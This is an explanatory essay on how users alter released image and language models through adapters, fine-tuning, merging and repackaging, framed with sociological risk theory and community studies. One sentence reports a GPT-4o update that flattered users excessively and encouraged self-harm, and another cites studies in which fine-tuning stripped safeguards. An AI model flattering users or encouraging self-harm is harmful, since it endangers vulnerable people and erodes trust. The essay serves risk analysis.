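# Repurposed generative AI models: how user communities change released models, and what this does to risk assessment

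## Released models and how users change them

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from many existing examples. ChatGPT runs on one, and so does Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI and its partners released in August 2022. A model's learned patterns are stored in its weights, a long list of numbers that determine how it turns a request into an output. The first Stable Diffusion had about a billion weights, and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI built in 2020, had 175 billion. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

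Repurposing means using a released model, deliberately or accidentally, for something its developer did not intend. Plenty of it is harmless. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, a user called BigHeadTF published an add-on that makes an image generator draw the Hulk as he looked in a 2008 film. Other repurposing causes serious harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Harmless and harmful repurposing rely on largely the same techniques.

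### What a developer keeps after release

Users can reach a hosted model only through a service its provider controls, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out a fuller range of access levels, with examples. Nobody outside Google can use Flamingo. People can use Midjourney through an app, and Claude 4 through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. OpenAI lets customers train GPT-5 further on their own examples, using OpenAI's machines. Anyone can download Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1. People often call such models "open source", but most of their developers publish the weights and not the training data or code.

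A developer can roll back a hosted model, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. A model repository (a site where people upload and download models) can also delete its copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but anyone who saved the file can upload it elsewhere.

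The provider of a hosted model can also check who its customers are, watch their requests, close accounts, and change a request before it reaches the model. CTPwiki's *OIN booklet*, a catalogue of image-generation tools and communities by Christian Ulrik Andersen, Nicolas Malevé and Pablo Velasco, describes an experiment by Andy Baio, who typed the unfinished phrase "a sign that spells" into OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. It returned pictures of people holding signs with words like "woman" and "black". OpenAI had been adding such words to users' requests to make the pictures more diverse, which changed the output without changing the model.

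The developer has none of this when users download the weights. The model can still come with safeguards, which are training or filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. But a user who runs it at home can switch off any filter outside the weights, and can alter the weights too. Users have good reasons to want a model nobody else controls. A hospital or law firm can keep confidential records on its own computers, and speakers of a minority language can adapt a model that its developer didn't build for them. DeepSeek R1's release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

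### Prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting, or typing a request, does not change the model's weights. Prompting a hosted model takes a phone and some willingness to try different wordings. Running a local model takes a computer with a modest graphics card (4 GB of memory was enough for the first Stable Diffusion) and more knowledge, because the programs people use at home have more settings, such as what the picture should leave out and which number fixes the random starting point. A hosted provider can read the prompts, although they often don't show what the output is for. The developer of a downloaded model cannot see the prompts or the outputs.

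Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The training program repeatedly compares the model's output with the examples and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which for a big model requires hardware that an amateur can't afford. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *LoRA* that full fine-tuning of GPT-3 takes 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory and produces a new 350 GB file for each task. Stable Diffusion is much smaller, but training Waifu Diffusion, an early anime version of it, still took at least 30 GB of memory when a good home graphics card had about 12 GB.

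When a provider fine-tunes a model as a service, it has the customer's examples and can refuse them. This does not guarantee that the model's safeguards stay in place. Several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite on undoing safeguards used such services. When users fine-tune a model on their own machines, the developer learns of it only if they publish the result.

### Adapters and their arithmetic

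An adapter is a small add-on file that changes a model's output without changing its original weights. Most adapters are made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced, and users also call the files LoRAs.

A model stores its weights in grids of numbers, or matrices. Take one such matrix, W, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning may change all dk of its entries. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction instead, which is the product of two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The product has the same shape as W, so the two can simply add up:

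W′ = W + BA

Training touches only B and A, which together hold r(d + k) numbers. The user picks r, the rank, and keeps it small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix's dimension in a language model. As for the rank, the commonest choice on one large hosting platform is 16, at 47.4%, according to *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), which looks for ways to recognise adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16:

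- Full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers
- LoRA: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8%

B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from the original model. The method assumes that a new task requires only a simple change, even to a complex model. This assumption held up well for GPT-3, where Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. A user who needs a more complex change can raise the rank, r, and at the full rank of the matrices LoRA comes close to ordinary fine-tuning.

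For sharing, the saving in storage matters most. With r = 4 and corrections to only two kinds of matrix, the file for an adapted GPT-3 shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted versions can share one copy of the base model, so together they take up 354 GB instead of 35 TB. Someone who already has the base model can download another version in seconds.

Because the correction is added to the weights, users can also stack adapters. Two adapters give W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, and the usual programs let the user set the strength of each. One picture on Civitai, of a young eel in the style of Rembrandt, was made with the base model FLUX and two LoRAs. Results become less predictable as more adapters are combined. *AutoLoRA* (2025), which proposes a way to select and blend adapters automatically, describes this as a weakness of earlier methods. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to test the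 combinations, because a thousand adapters for the same base model make 499,500 possible pairs, even before varying their strengths.

Making a LoRA takes little equipment. According to CTPwiki, training one takes half an hour on a Mac with an M3 chip, though a laptop gives better results if it runs for a day. Civitai and other sites will do the training for a fee. As few as 10 to 20 pictures can teach a style or subject, according to *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024). Most of the skill is in choosing and labelling them. Many anime models were trained on tags from Danbooru, an image board, so a popular tutorial advises LoRA makers to check how often a tag occurs there. The tag "road" occurs about 13,000 times, but "dirt_road" occurs only 395 times, which is too few for the model to learn the term well. An adapter that has been trained too much, which users call "overcooked", starts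 copying the backgrounds of its example pictures along with the subject.

The catalogue reports its own test with the sculptor Louise Bourgeois. When prompted for Bourgeois in the studio, a base model drew an older woman with a vague likeness to her, sitting at a table in contemporary clothes. With a LoRA trained on about a dozen photographs, the same model produced the artist's ironic smile and showed her touching the sculptures, though the portraits were still crude.

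### Merging, repackaging and building in

A derivative is any model made from another by fine-tuning, an adapter, merging or repackaging. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually ones that descend from the same base, for instance by averaging them. It requires no examples or training, only software to combine the weights and enough memory to load the files. Users can also merge an adapter into its base by adding the adapter's update to the base weights once (W + BA) and saving the result as a complete model, which then has no separate adapter file to inspect.

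Repackaging converts a model into a compressed format that runs on ordinary computers, without training it further. The main method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight but only 3.5 GB at 4 bits, so it can run on a decent laptop instead of needing a special graphics card. One person with some technical knowledge converts the model, and everyone else downloads the result. Many people then build on the repackaged copy rather than on the developer's original. According to a 2026 report by the repository Hugging Face, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, Unsloth, a community account that publishes such copies, is the third-largest source of derivatives there, behind Alibaba's Qwen models and Google.

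Users can also build an unmodified model into another program. This usually takes some programming, although ComfyUI, a free program for image generation, lets people chain models together by drawing connections on a screen. One example of a reused model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and which matches pictures with text. The volunteers of LAION, a German non-profit, used CLIP to filter billions of captioned images from the web. Stable Diffusion was trained on those images and has CLIP built in to encode the user's request.

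In a newer variant, an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, chooses among adapters as if they were tools. *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026) presents this as a way to give a small model many narrow skills on modest hardware. The paper acknowledges that the method could also make it easier to add undesirable specialisations to an open model, but adds that full fine-tuning could already do everything the adapters do. That seems right, and it applies to adapters generally. They have increased the number of people who can alter a model much more than they have expanded what an alteration can achieve.

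The original developer can see only some of these changes. When an outside program calls a hosted model, the provider sees the requests but not necessarily the product around them. When people merge or repackage an open-weight model, or build it into other software, the developer sees only what they publish, and only if they say which model they started from. Civitai helps by including a field for the base model on each model's page. But Casper and colleagues describe open-weight models as the work of many successive contributors, often in different countries, which makes it hard to work out who introduced a harmful behaviour.

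### Where people share models, and who they are

Hugging Face (2026) reports that its model-sharing platform grew in 2025 to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models of all kinds. About half of those models have fewer than 200 downloads each. Companies, university laboratories and hobbyists all publish there. Independent developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, and many of them compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models. Scientists use open models for protein folding and drug discovery, in projects that sometimes have hundreds of contributors. Robotics has recently grown fastest, from 1,145 shared datasets in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025.

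Civitai deals only in image generation and looks more like an art gallery than a software archive. Its users are largely enthusiasts, especially anime fans, and they pay one another in a site currency called Buzz, including bounties for LoRAs they want but cannot make. Projects there drift from their original purpose. The Pony models, for example, started as an attempt to draw better *My Little Pony* characters and grew into a large family of models valued for reliable body poses. CTPwiki also calls the site's moderation very lax and finds that it does little to prevent abuse. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* summarises the motives of LoRA makers as ranging from benign customisation to the deliberate creation of sexual content.

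Much of the know-how for changing models is in Reddit groups, Discord channels and YouTube videos, where professionals and beginners trade settings and error messages. Contributors vary in how sure they are of their advice, and one tutorial's only guidance on a setting is "no idea just leave it at 1".

People without a computer that can run a model can use someone else's. AI Horde's *What is the AI-Horde?* describes a free network of volunteers who lend out their machines. Lenders earn points called kudos, which move their own requests up the queue. Games and apps can also send requests to the network. So far it runs models but does not train them. AI Horde screens for illegal content by analysing prompts, checking images with machine vision and having people review them, and it deletes images that fail. So even when the company that made an open-weight model isn't monitoring how people use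 it, someone else may well be.

### How developers state intended use

Developers state how they intend their models to be used in licences, documentation and usage policies. A licence sets the terms for copying and using the weights. The first Stable Diffusion licence allowed commercial use but listed prohibited uses, including harassment, exploiting minors and giving medical advice. Meta also attaches restrictions to its Llama models. Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model used in the agent experiments, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no such list, so Alibaba's intended uses have to be found in the documentation.

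The documentation for a released model is usually a model card, a page that ideally lists how the developer made and tested the model, what it is for and where it fails. Hugging Face creates a blank card with every upload, and some uploaders leave it blank. On Civitai, the description is more likely to contain a joke and a request for tips. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* found detailed training information for fewer than a quarter of the LoRAs it examined. The trigger words, which a user types to bring out an adapter's effect, may not help either. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) reports that a large portion of those on Civitai are not valid English words. Without useful descriptions or trigger words, someone unfamiliar with a model has to run it to find out what it draws.

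The provider of a hosted model can enforce its usage policy by cutting off users who break it. A downloaded model may come with the same policy, but the provider can't cut off access to the user's copy. CTPwiki reports that the notices accompanying image models often prohibit deepfakes (fake pictures of real people), and that a quick search of Civitai still turned up many LoRAs that impersonate actors, politicians and porn stars. The maker of each LoRA can write a new statement of intended use, copy the original model's or provide none.

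## What a risk object is and how one becomes many

Someone who trains an adapter on photographs of one woman endangers a person the base model's developer has probably never heard of. Calling both the base model and the adapter "risky" hides this difference. Sociologists have a more exact vocabulary, developed by studying things like railway tunnels and chemicals, that fits released models fairly well.

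### The parts of a risk

In 1992 the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner argued that any particular risk has at least three elements: an object that people consider the source of the danger, a harm it might do, and a claimed causal link between the two. The warning that "AI is dangerous" includes an object but no specific harm or causal link.

Boholm and Corvellec (2011), in *A relational theory of risk*, define risk as a relationship between a risk object, which is the dangerous thing, and an object at risk, which is the valued thing it threatens. The relationship depends on an observer who considers that the risk object threatens the object at risk in some causal way and under certain circumstances. "Object" has a very broad meaning. Boholm and Corvellec (2015), in *The role of valuation practices for risk identification*, count lightning, smoking and new legislation among possible risk objects,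 and money, principles and nations among possible objects at risk.

The circumstances matter because a risk object may never do any damage, as when nobody uses an adapter. A causal link is also needed because resemblance alone doesn't make a model a risk to anyone. An anime model may share a base with a model that people use for abusive pictures, but somebody still has to show how the anime model would lead to the harm.

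What people value determines what they see as a risk. Boholm sat in on meetings of Swedish officials and consultants who were planning a railway line, and one risk they listed was the discovery of a new species of bird or plant along the route. They gave this the lowest probability on their scale, 1 out of 5, and the highest consequence, 5 out of 5. They saw it as a risk because conservation law could delay construction, and they cared about the schedule and the budget.

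### Several people, one risk object

von Scheve and Lange (2023), in *Risk entanglement and the social relationality of risk*, retell another of Boholm and Corvellec's railway cases, in which groundwater leaked into a tunnel. The engineers feared for the tunnel, and the leak was their risk object. Nearby farmers feared for their harvest, because the leak was draining their soil, and their risk object was the tunnel itself. Other people may agree on the risk object and still fear for different things. In the COVID-19 pandemic both politicians and businesses saw the virus as a threat, the politicians to social order and the businesses to their revenue.

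Von Scheve and Lange call such a situation risk entanglement, because what each party does about its own fear affects the others. For example, a lockdown protects social order but costs a business its revenue. The parties may then become risk objects to each other, which they call risk reciprocity. Their evidence is 68 interviews in German banking, politics and government, plus a year of observing a parliamentary committee. Bankers feared that regulators would cut into their profits, and regulators feared that bankers would get round the rules, with one supervisor admitting that "somebody always slips through the cracks".

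The same thing could happen on a model repository. If the site deletes adapters of real people's faces, its users might start to see the site as a threat to their collections and move the files somewhere its moderators can't reach. This is a guess by analogy, since the interviews were about finance.

Von Scheve and Lange also borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. People who make a decision run a risk, while people who only suffer its effects face a danger. The maker of a face adapter runs a risk, perhaps of a ban or a lawsuit. The woman whose likeness it reproduces faces a danger, because she had no part in the decision and may not know that the file exists.

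### Users who leave the script

The relational theory explains how people come to see an object as dangerous, but it explains less about how the object acquires unplanned uses. The best guide to those uses is Madeleine Akrich, a French sociologist who followed a solar lighting kit from its designers in France to its users in Africa. Her account is a chapter in Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), a collection on how technologies take shape.

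Akrich argues that designers imagine a user with certain skills and motives, and build the object for that person. Akrich calls the result a script. The designers of the lighting kit imagined a user who might break it, so they gave it non-standard plugs and sealed batteries, and left out a separate switch because someone might use it to get into the circuit. Users then found that the fixed wires didn't suit their rooms, and that shops outside the capital didn't stock the batteries. The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach, and the contractor who installed the kit forbade them to call a local electrician.

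A small petrol generator in Senegal had a much looser script. The authorities gave generators to village youth groups, which lent them to members and rented them to other villagers. This was possible because the generator had a trailer, so people could move it, and a fuel tank, which made it easy to charge each renter for what they used.

A hosted model is more like the lighting kit, and an open-weight model is more like the generator, though the comparison understates what users can do with an open-weight model, because the youth groups did not rebuild their generators. A model's script includes its safeguards. If we follow Akrich in considering the notices and contracts that come with an object, it also includes the licence and the model card. Akrich admits that the plugs and batteries had not seemed important before the trip to Africa. Anyone who assesses a model before release is in a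 similar position, because they have not yet seen how people will use it.

Different groups can also see different things in an object without altering it. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker called this interpretive flexibility in the 1980s. Their best-known example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the nineteenth century, which athletic young men saw as a chance to show off and many other people saw as dangerous. In their account, the disagreement faded as the low bicycle with air-filled tyres became the standard design. There is less reason to expect such agreement about an open-weight model, because a group that dislikes the common version can make its own.

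### Two senses of splintering

Splintering is the change from one risk object, the released model, to many, each with its own objects at risk. In material splintering, people make more artefacts, such as adapters, merged models and repackaged copies. In interpretive splintering, people come to see the same artefact as a source of more dangers.

A risk is a triple (o, v, c), where o is the risk object, v the valued thing at risk and c the causal link. Material splintering adds a new artefact to serve as o, while interpretive splintering adds a new v and c to an existing artefact. Interpretive splintering can also be seen as creating a new risk object, even though the artefact is the same, because, as Boholm and Corvellec point out, to identify a risk object is to emphasise some of a thing's characteristics and play down others. An illustrator who fears an image model is thinking of its ability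 to imitate styles, while someone who feels insulted by its pictures of their country is thinking of its stereotypes, so on this view the same file contains two risk objects.

Interpretive splintering is much older than AI. Car makers installed air bags to save lives. *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004), a history of US car safety, describes the mid-1990s reaction to the accusation that air bags were killing dozens of people.

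Hardy and Maguire (2020), in *Organizations, risk translation, and the ecology of risks*, studied a slower case, in which organisations in two countries dealt with bisphenol A, a chemical in baby bottles and food-can linings, from 1993 to 2013. The science did not settle whether it was harmful, so the organisations turned the question into risks they already knew how to manage, such as a loss of reputation or trouble with regulators. Hardy and Maguire call this risk translation, and the resulting set of interacting risks an ecology. They quote a simpler example from earlier work, a wet-floor sign in a supermarket, which protects shoppers from slipping and the shop from lawsuits. A repository could translate the risk from a face adapter in the same way, from a danger to the woman's privacy into a danger to the site's reputation. The site might then delete the adapters that attract complaints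 and leave the rest.

Researchers have found another object at risk for an image model whose weights nobody has changed. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2026), in *I don’t see myself represented here at all*, gathered responses from 133 crowdworkers and interviewed 14 people about representational harms (output that demeans a group or leaves it out) in Stable Diffusion's pictures. Earlier research had mostly measured bias by computer, which can show that pictures are skewed but not what the people they are supposed to depict think is at stake.

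The table works through one image model, with two derivatives of it.

| Risk object | Object at risk | Causal link |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | Illustrators' income | Clients generate pictures that they would otherwise have commissioned |
| The base model | The standing of people whom its pictures caricature or omit | The model reproduces biases in its training pictures, and users spread the results |
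| An adapter of one woman's face | Her privacy | Anyone with the base model can add the file and make pictures of her without her consent |
| A repackaged copy carrying malware | The hobbyist's own computer | The hobbyist opens the file and hidden code runs |

The top two rows describe the same file and differ only in how it is interpreted. The other two require people other than the developer to make new artefacts.

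The causal links also need very different evidence. To support the claim about illustrators, someone would have to compare commissions before and after the model's release and separate the model's effect from other changes in the market. A few recognisable pictures are enough to support the claim about the woman's privacy. A security specialist can check the repackaged copy for malware without generating any pictures, because that harm doesn't depend on what the model can draw. Malware is in the table because people who want a model that fits on a laptop often have to get it from a stranger.

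*Risk, Danger, and Trust*, a later refinement of the relational theory, argues that people shut out a threatening object only if they choose to distrust it. A hobbyist may know that some copies of a model carry malware, but trust a popular uploader and download one anyway. The hobbyist still sees a risk and accepts it.

The two kinds of splintering create different problems for an assessor. Before release, an assessor can partly anticipate interpretive splintering by asking more kinds of people what they fear from the model. Interviews with illustrators, for example, would have identified the first row of the table. But interviews can't identify the adapter in the third row, because nobody has made it yet. At most, an assessor can train a few sample adapters and hope they resemble the ones users will make.

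### Four types of repurposing

Repurposing can be deliberate or accidental, and it can change the model or leave it as it was. The University of Sydney's *The Undersphere* (2025), a summary of research on one community of users, describes effects on society that are also partly intentional and partly not. Combining these two distinctions gives four types of repurposing. This classification is only for convenience and does not come from any of the sources above.

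| | Model unchanged | Model changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | Andy Baio types an unfinished phrase into DALL-E, which exposes the words OpenAI is adding to requests | A Civitai user trains an adapter that draws the Hulk as he looked in a 2008 film |
| **Accidental** | A teacher asks an image generator for pictures of people in another country, and the class takes them as typical | A shop fine-tunes a chat model on its customer emails and weakens its safeguards without noticing |

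The deliberate cases are real, but the accidental ones are hypothetical. Real examples of accidents are harder to find because the people involved tend not to report them or not to know they happened.

Each type describes what somebody did, so the same file can fall under several types. Suppose someone merges a pornographic model with a popular portrait model and uploads the result under a vague name. A second person downloads it to make birthday cards and gets nude images. The first person deliberately changed a model, and the second accidentally repurposed one without changing it further.

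The columns are easier to check than the rows. Anyone with both sets of weights can compare them and see whether they differ, but telling an accident from a deliberate act requires knowing what the person meant, which is rarely clear from an uploaded file. It can also be hard to decide whether a use counts as repurposing at all, because that depends on what the developer intended. If the licence has no list of prohibited uses and the model card is blank, there may be little evidence of that intent.

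Harm is deliberately left out of the grid. Each of the four boxes can hold both harmless and harmful cases. For example, the box that holds the Hulk case also holds the adapter of the woman's face.

### Is this just dual use?

One objection is that older terms already cover all this. A technology is dual-use if it has both peaceful and military uses or, more loosely, both good and bad ones. Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads through most of the economy and makes other inventions possible, as electricity did. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) already traces the growing set of risks to generative AI's general-purpose nature and includes risks that arise in downstream use.

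The sceptic is partly right. If people only used models as released, the idea of splintering would add little to "general-purpose technology" except a habit of asking who is at risk, which hardly needs a new word. The habit is still useful, because "dual use" sorts uses into good and bad without specifying for whom, and the same picture can be good for a client and bad for an illustrator.

Material splintering is the main reason to use the word. Both older terms describe one technology with many uses, and they suggest that whoever controls the technology is the person to talk to. But a derivative has its own maker and its own page, and it can stay in circulation after the developer has withdrawn or corrected the original. Asking which artefact threatens whom, and how, also shows who could step in. In the table, whoever checks uploads for malware is best placed to protect the hobbyist's computer.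 For the woman it is the site that hosts the adapter, and for the illustrators it may be nobody in the AI business. None of this is unique to AI, and the term would also apply to other software, which programmers have altered and redistributed for decades.

### Can anyone count risk objects?

A count of risk objects might seem meaningless if a risk object depends on who is looking. The railway planners had this problem. About 15 of them wrote risks on sticky notes at a meeting in March 2007, and by April they had a list of 125. Somebody proposed merging two of them. On other occasions, the project leader wanted to split a landslide risk into parts, and someone asked whether two traffic problems were the same one. The plan presented in May contained 86 risks, but this didn't mean that the railway had become a third safer.

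The best approach is to count artefacts and risks separately. Two people with opposite views of image models can agree on how many adapters a repository lists on a given day if they share a rule for duplicates. To count risks, they must first settle whose concerns to include and when two risks are the same. The total then describes the risks only from that stated position, but two assessors who use the same rules can compare their results.

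Carolan (2006), in *Risk, Trust and 'The Beyond' of the Environment*, which deals with mad cow disease in the United States, argues that risky objects exist whether or not anyone recognises them, but have no meaning for people until they enter social life. High doses of radiation, for example, alter genes whether or not anyone knows it. But turning a measurement into a statement of risk requires judgement. With dioxin from a power plant, someone has to choose where in the chimney to take the sample, and whether the dose should be safe for an infant or a middle-aged man. An assessor of an image model makes similar choices about which requests to try and whose reaction to the pictures should count.

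The relational theory is weakest on harms that nobody has noticed. If only its maker knows about an adapter of a woman's face, and the maker sees nothing wrong with it, then strictly speaking there is no risk relationship, because no observer has drawn one. Carolan's position handles this case better because it holds that the file can already do damage, even if nobody has recognised the danger. The observer need not be the victim. A researcher who searches a repository for adapters of real people can find the file and work out whom it threatens.

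The number of files is therefore a poor measure of the number of risks, and it can be too low or too high. The base model in the table is one file with two risks, while a thousand adapters that draw cartoon ponies in slightly different poses may add no risk that anyone can describe.

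## Studies of the communities that repurpose models

People who make adapters rarely explain on the repository page why they made them or whether they worried about how others would use them. To find out, researchers read what users write in forums, follow their activity on repositories or interview them. These methods are good for studying motives, the rules a group sets itself, and how people gradually take up uses they hadn't planned, but they are poor at showing how common a practice is or how much harm it does, because the people who post or agree to an interview aren't a random sample of users.

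### The Undersphere

Stilinovic, Bailo and Hutchinson (2025) named these groups Underspheres in *Creative Underspheres and democratic challenges*, defining them as networked communities brought together by creative exchange. The University of Sydney adds that they are decentralised and informal, and that their members often take generative AI well beyond its original purpose. The members have no ties to the developers, and outsiders often can't trace them. In a commentary for general readers, *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons* (Route Fifty, 2025), the same researchers list Hugging Face, Reddit groups and GitHub (where programmers work on software together) as existing sites where members gather.

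The research is a single case study of exchanges on r/StableDiffusion, a Reddit group about the image generator. The authors use these exchanges to illustrate the concept of an Undersphere and to outline how creative use of generative AI might do harm. They then compare the harms with the EU AI Act, which they criticise for focusing on intended uses. One case is enough to introduce the concept and show that such a community exists, but not to show how many others there are or whether r/StableDiffusion is typical of them. The case also doesn't test the concept, because the authors use it as an illustration.

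The researchers' main point about harm is that an Undersphere's outputs can have both intended and unintended effects on society, and that the same communities also produce harmless art. They return to the example of deepfake pornography. Someone who makes a sexual video of a real person without her consent does so intentionally, but the researchers also blame such videos for weakening trust in digital information, which most of the makers probably don't intend.

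According to the commentary, Reddit users began making deepfake pornography in 2017, using technology developed for other purposes, and governments did not start trying to regulate it until 2019. The commentary also cites an analysis of more than 95,000 deepfake videos, 98% of which were pornographic. Because that figure counts videos rather than people, a few prolific makers could account for most of them. The history begins five years before Stable Diffusion came out, so it must concern groups other than the one in the case study.

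Neither the article's abstract nor the commentary uses the terms "risk object" or "splintering". The closest idea is "cascading risks", which, according to the commentary, arise as people reuse and adapt content and code. This resembles material splintering, in which each reuse can add a new artefact, but the idea of cascading risks doesn't separate the artefact from the people it threatens.

It is also unclear how much of the activity in such communities is creative exchange. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) sorts 810 conversations about generative AI from online creative communities. Users added to the group's shared knowledge in only 80 of them (9.9%). Of those 80, 23 included detailed descriptions of how someone had made something, and 19 included requests for criticism of a user's own work. Other communities may differ, but a researcher who picks out the creative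 exchanges in a forum could easily be describing a small part of its activity.

### Communities that move on

If a community forms around a model, its members might notice and respond when the model causes problems. Open-source software projects often work this way, with a core of regular contributors who stay for years, fix faults and argue about the rules.

Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, studied user activity around models on Hugging Face. They collected every discussion comment and pull request (a proposed change to a model's files) made between May 2022 and December 2024 for about 1.1 million models. Only 8.5% of the models had any comments or pull requests. Activity around a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people, and even these figures include bots and occasional late comments.

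To see how interest changes over time, they took the models with at least 100 days of activity and lined them up by the date of the first comment. Comments and contributors peaked early, fell steeply and levelled off after about 50 days. They then measured the trend for each model with ten or more contributors, using a statistic called Kendall's τ. In its simplest form, it compares every pair of weeks in a model's history:

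τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs in which the later week is busier, and D is the number in which it is quieter. A steady rise gives 1 and a steady fall gives −1. Communities with more than 100 contributors consistently scored below −0.3, so the later week was quieter in at least 65% of pairs, leaving ties aside. The biggest communities on Hugging Face declined most reliably, whereas popular open-source software projects usually last longer than less popular ones.

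People probably leave a model when something better comes out because outsiders can do little to improve a finished one. They can correct its documentation, but they can't repair its weights line by line like code, and its developer would often rather use computing power to build a new model than to update an old one. Choksi and colleagues call these communities nomadic. Their main example is the users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, who move from each new release to the next in their comments. The researchers found similar patterns around models tagged for art, finance, role-playing and adult content. Meanwhile, the number of comments on the whole site was 769% higher in the last three months of the data than in the first three.

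This matters for risk because anyone can still download a model after the people involved with it have left. Someone who discovers a fault six months after its release may find nobody to report it to.

A few models do keep a community, and the researchers read all the discussions around the most persistent ones. Four of them show how differently things can go:

- **Llama 3**, from Meta, required users to accept a licence and hand over personal details before downloading it. Much of the discussion was about this barrier. One thread about rejected requests drew 53 responses, and some users pointed others to copies that people had uploaded elsewhere.
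- **OrangeMix**, an anime image model, belonged to one person. Its model card made users responsible for any sexual images, and admitted that many of the merged models drew on a leaked one. Users still asked whether they could use it commercially.
- **Whisper**, OpenAI's speech recognition model, had an employee of Hugging Face who wrote 29% of the comments, mostly to help people with technical problems.
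- **Geneformer**, a model for studying gene activity, had a maintainer who answered requests for data and code, and outsiders made substantial technical contributions.

Of the four cases, only Geneformer looks much like a traditional open-source project. It was also the only one with both an open training process and no restrictions on use, though one case isn't enough to show that openness was the reason. Choksi and colleagues conclude that open models mostly attract communities of users, who ask for help and access, rather than developers. The governance questions were mainly about licences, access and data, and hardly about harm to outsiders.

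Comments are an imperfect measure of community and a worse measure of use, since many people download a model without commenting on it. The paper also acknowledges that plenty of discussion happens on Discord and Reddit. EleutherAI, a research group with many volunteers, holds most of its discussions on Discord and uses Hugging Face mainly to store weights. The 8.5% figure therefore probably underestimates the share of models that have a community.

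### What makers of image models want

In *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had made derivatives of image models and shared them online. Each interview took 75 to 90 minutes. Seventeen participants did this as a hobby, and the other two took commissions. The participants included a hair designer, a physiotherapist and several engineers.

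Some model creators wanted images that the base model couldn't produce. One asked Stable Diffusion XL for a hanbok, a traditional Korean costume, and got either a Japanese kimono or something unrelated, so he collected pictures of hanboks, labelled each by hand and trained his own version. A hair designer who made a model of Afro hair textures bought photographs in person at a salon so that he might one day claim copyright in the model.

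Others thought more about their audience. They looked at what was popular and tried to find a subject nobody had covered, and some hoped to earn an income like a YouTuber's. One interviewee, who made superhero models, said that "ethics are boring" and that people keep producing sexually offensive models because audiences want them.

The researchers showed all 19 participants a guideline based on Civitai's rules, which prohibit certain models of minors and real people. All of them recognised that models for making sexual images of children, or realistic pictures of identifiable people, could lead to further harm after release. Twelve wanted platforms to take firm action against seriously harmful models. The other seven had reservations about strict rules, mainly because they couldn't be sure that their own models were safe. They didn't know everything that had gone into the base model, and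 they couldn't see what users did with those models.

Some interviewees had run into these problems themselves. One man had found people using his model to make pornography, which he had never wanted. A woman who combined other people's models for her own projects sometimes came across harmful ones, and began testing models before she used them. A third interviewee, who made memes of football players, thought the ban on models of real people was unfair to humour. Several asked for more specific rules, such as which training pictures are acceptable.

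Most interviewees cared more about their own communities than about the platforms. Seventeen relied on their community for help, usually on a Discord server, where members tested each other's unfinished models and suggested corrections. These groups also had rules, mostly about giving credit and not copying, and a member who copied another's model could lose their membership. But one interviewee said his group did not strictly enforce rules against explicit harms unless the harms affected members.

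The most useful finding for thinking about risk is that the communities govern themselves, but usually to protect members' work or reputations. A woman whose photographs someone has used to train an adapter is not a member, and neither are most of the artists whose pictures the interviewees had collected from the web. Many of those pictures had no confirmed licence, but some interviewees considered using them more or less fair use.

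The same priorities affected how the interviewees documented their models. The researchers proposed a tool for recording a model's sources, training methods and safety checks to help users. Interviewees liked it largely as a way to limit their own liability and promote their accounts. Their documentation usually covered permitted uses and attribution but left out training details. This may help explain why so few LoRAs on Civitai come with detailed training information.

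Six of the 19 shared their models only in private channels, with friends, colleagues or other people they trusted, so a count of public repositories would miss those models. In these channels, they worried less about theft and about being blamed for pictures strangers made.

Kang and colleagues note that their sample was American, mostly male and limited to image models. They also noticed people in pilot interviews giving answers that made them look responsible, so they changed the questions to make problems easier to admit. The change probably helped, but someone who makes abusive adapters is unlikely to answer a university's flyer. The twelve-to-seven split shows that makers disagree about strict rules, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how many support them.

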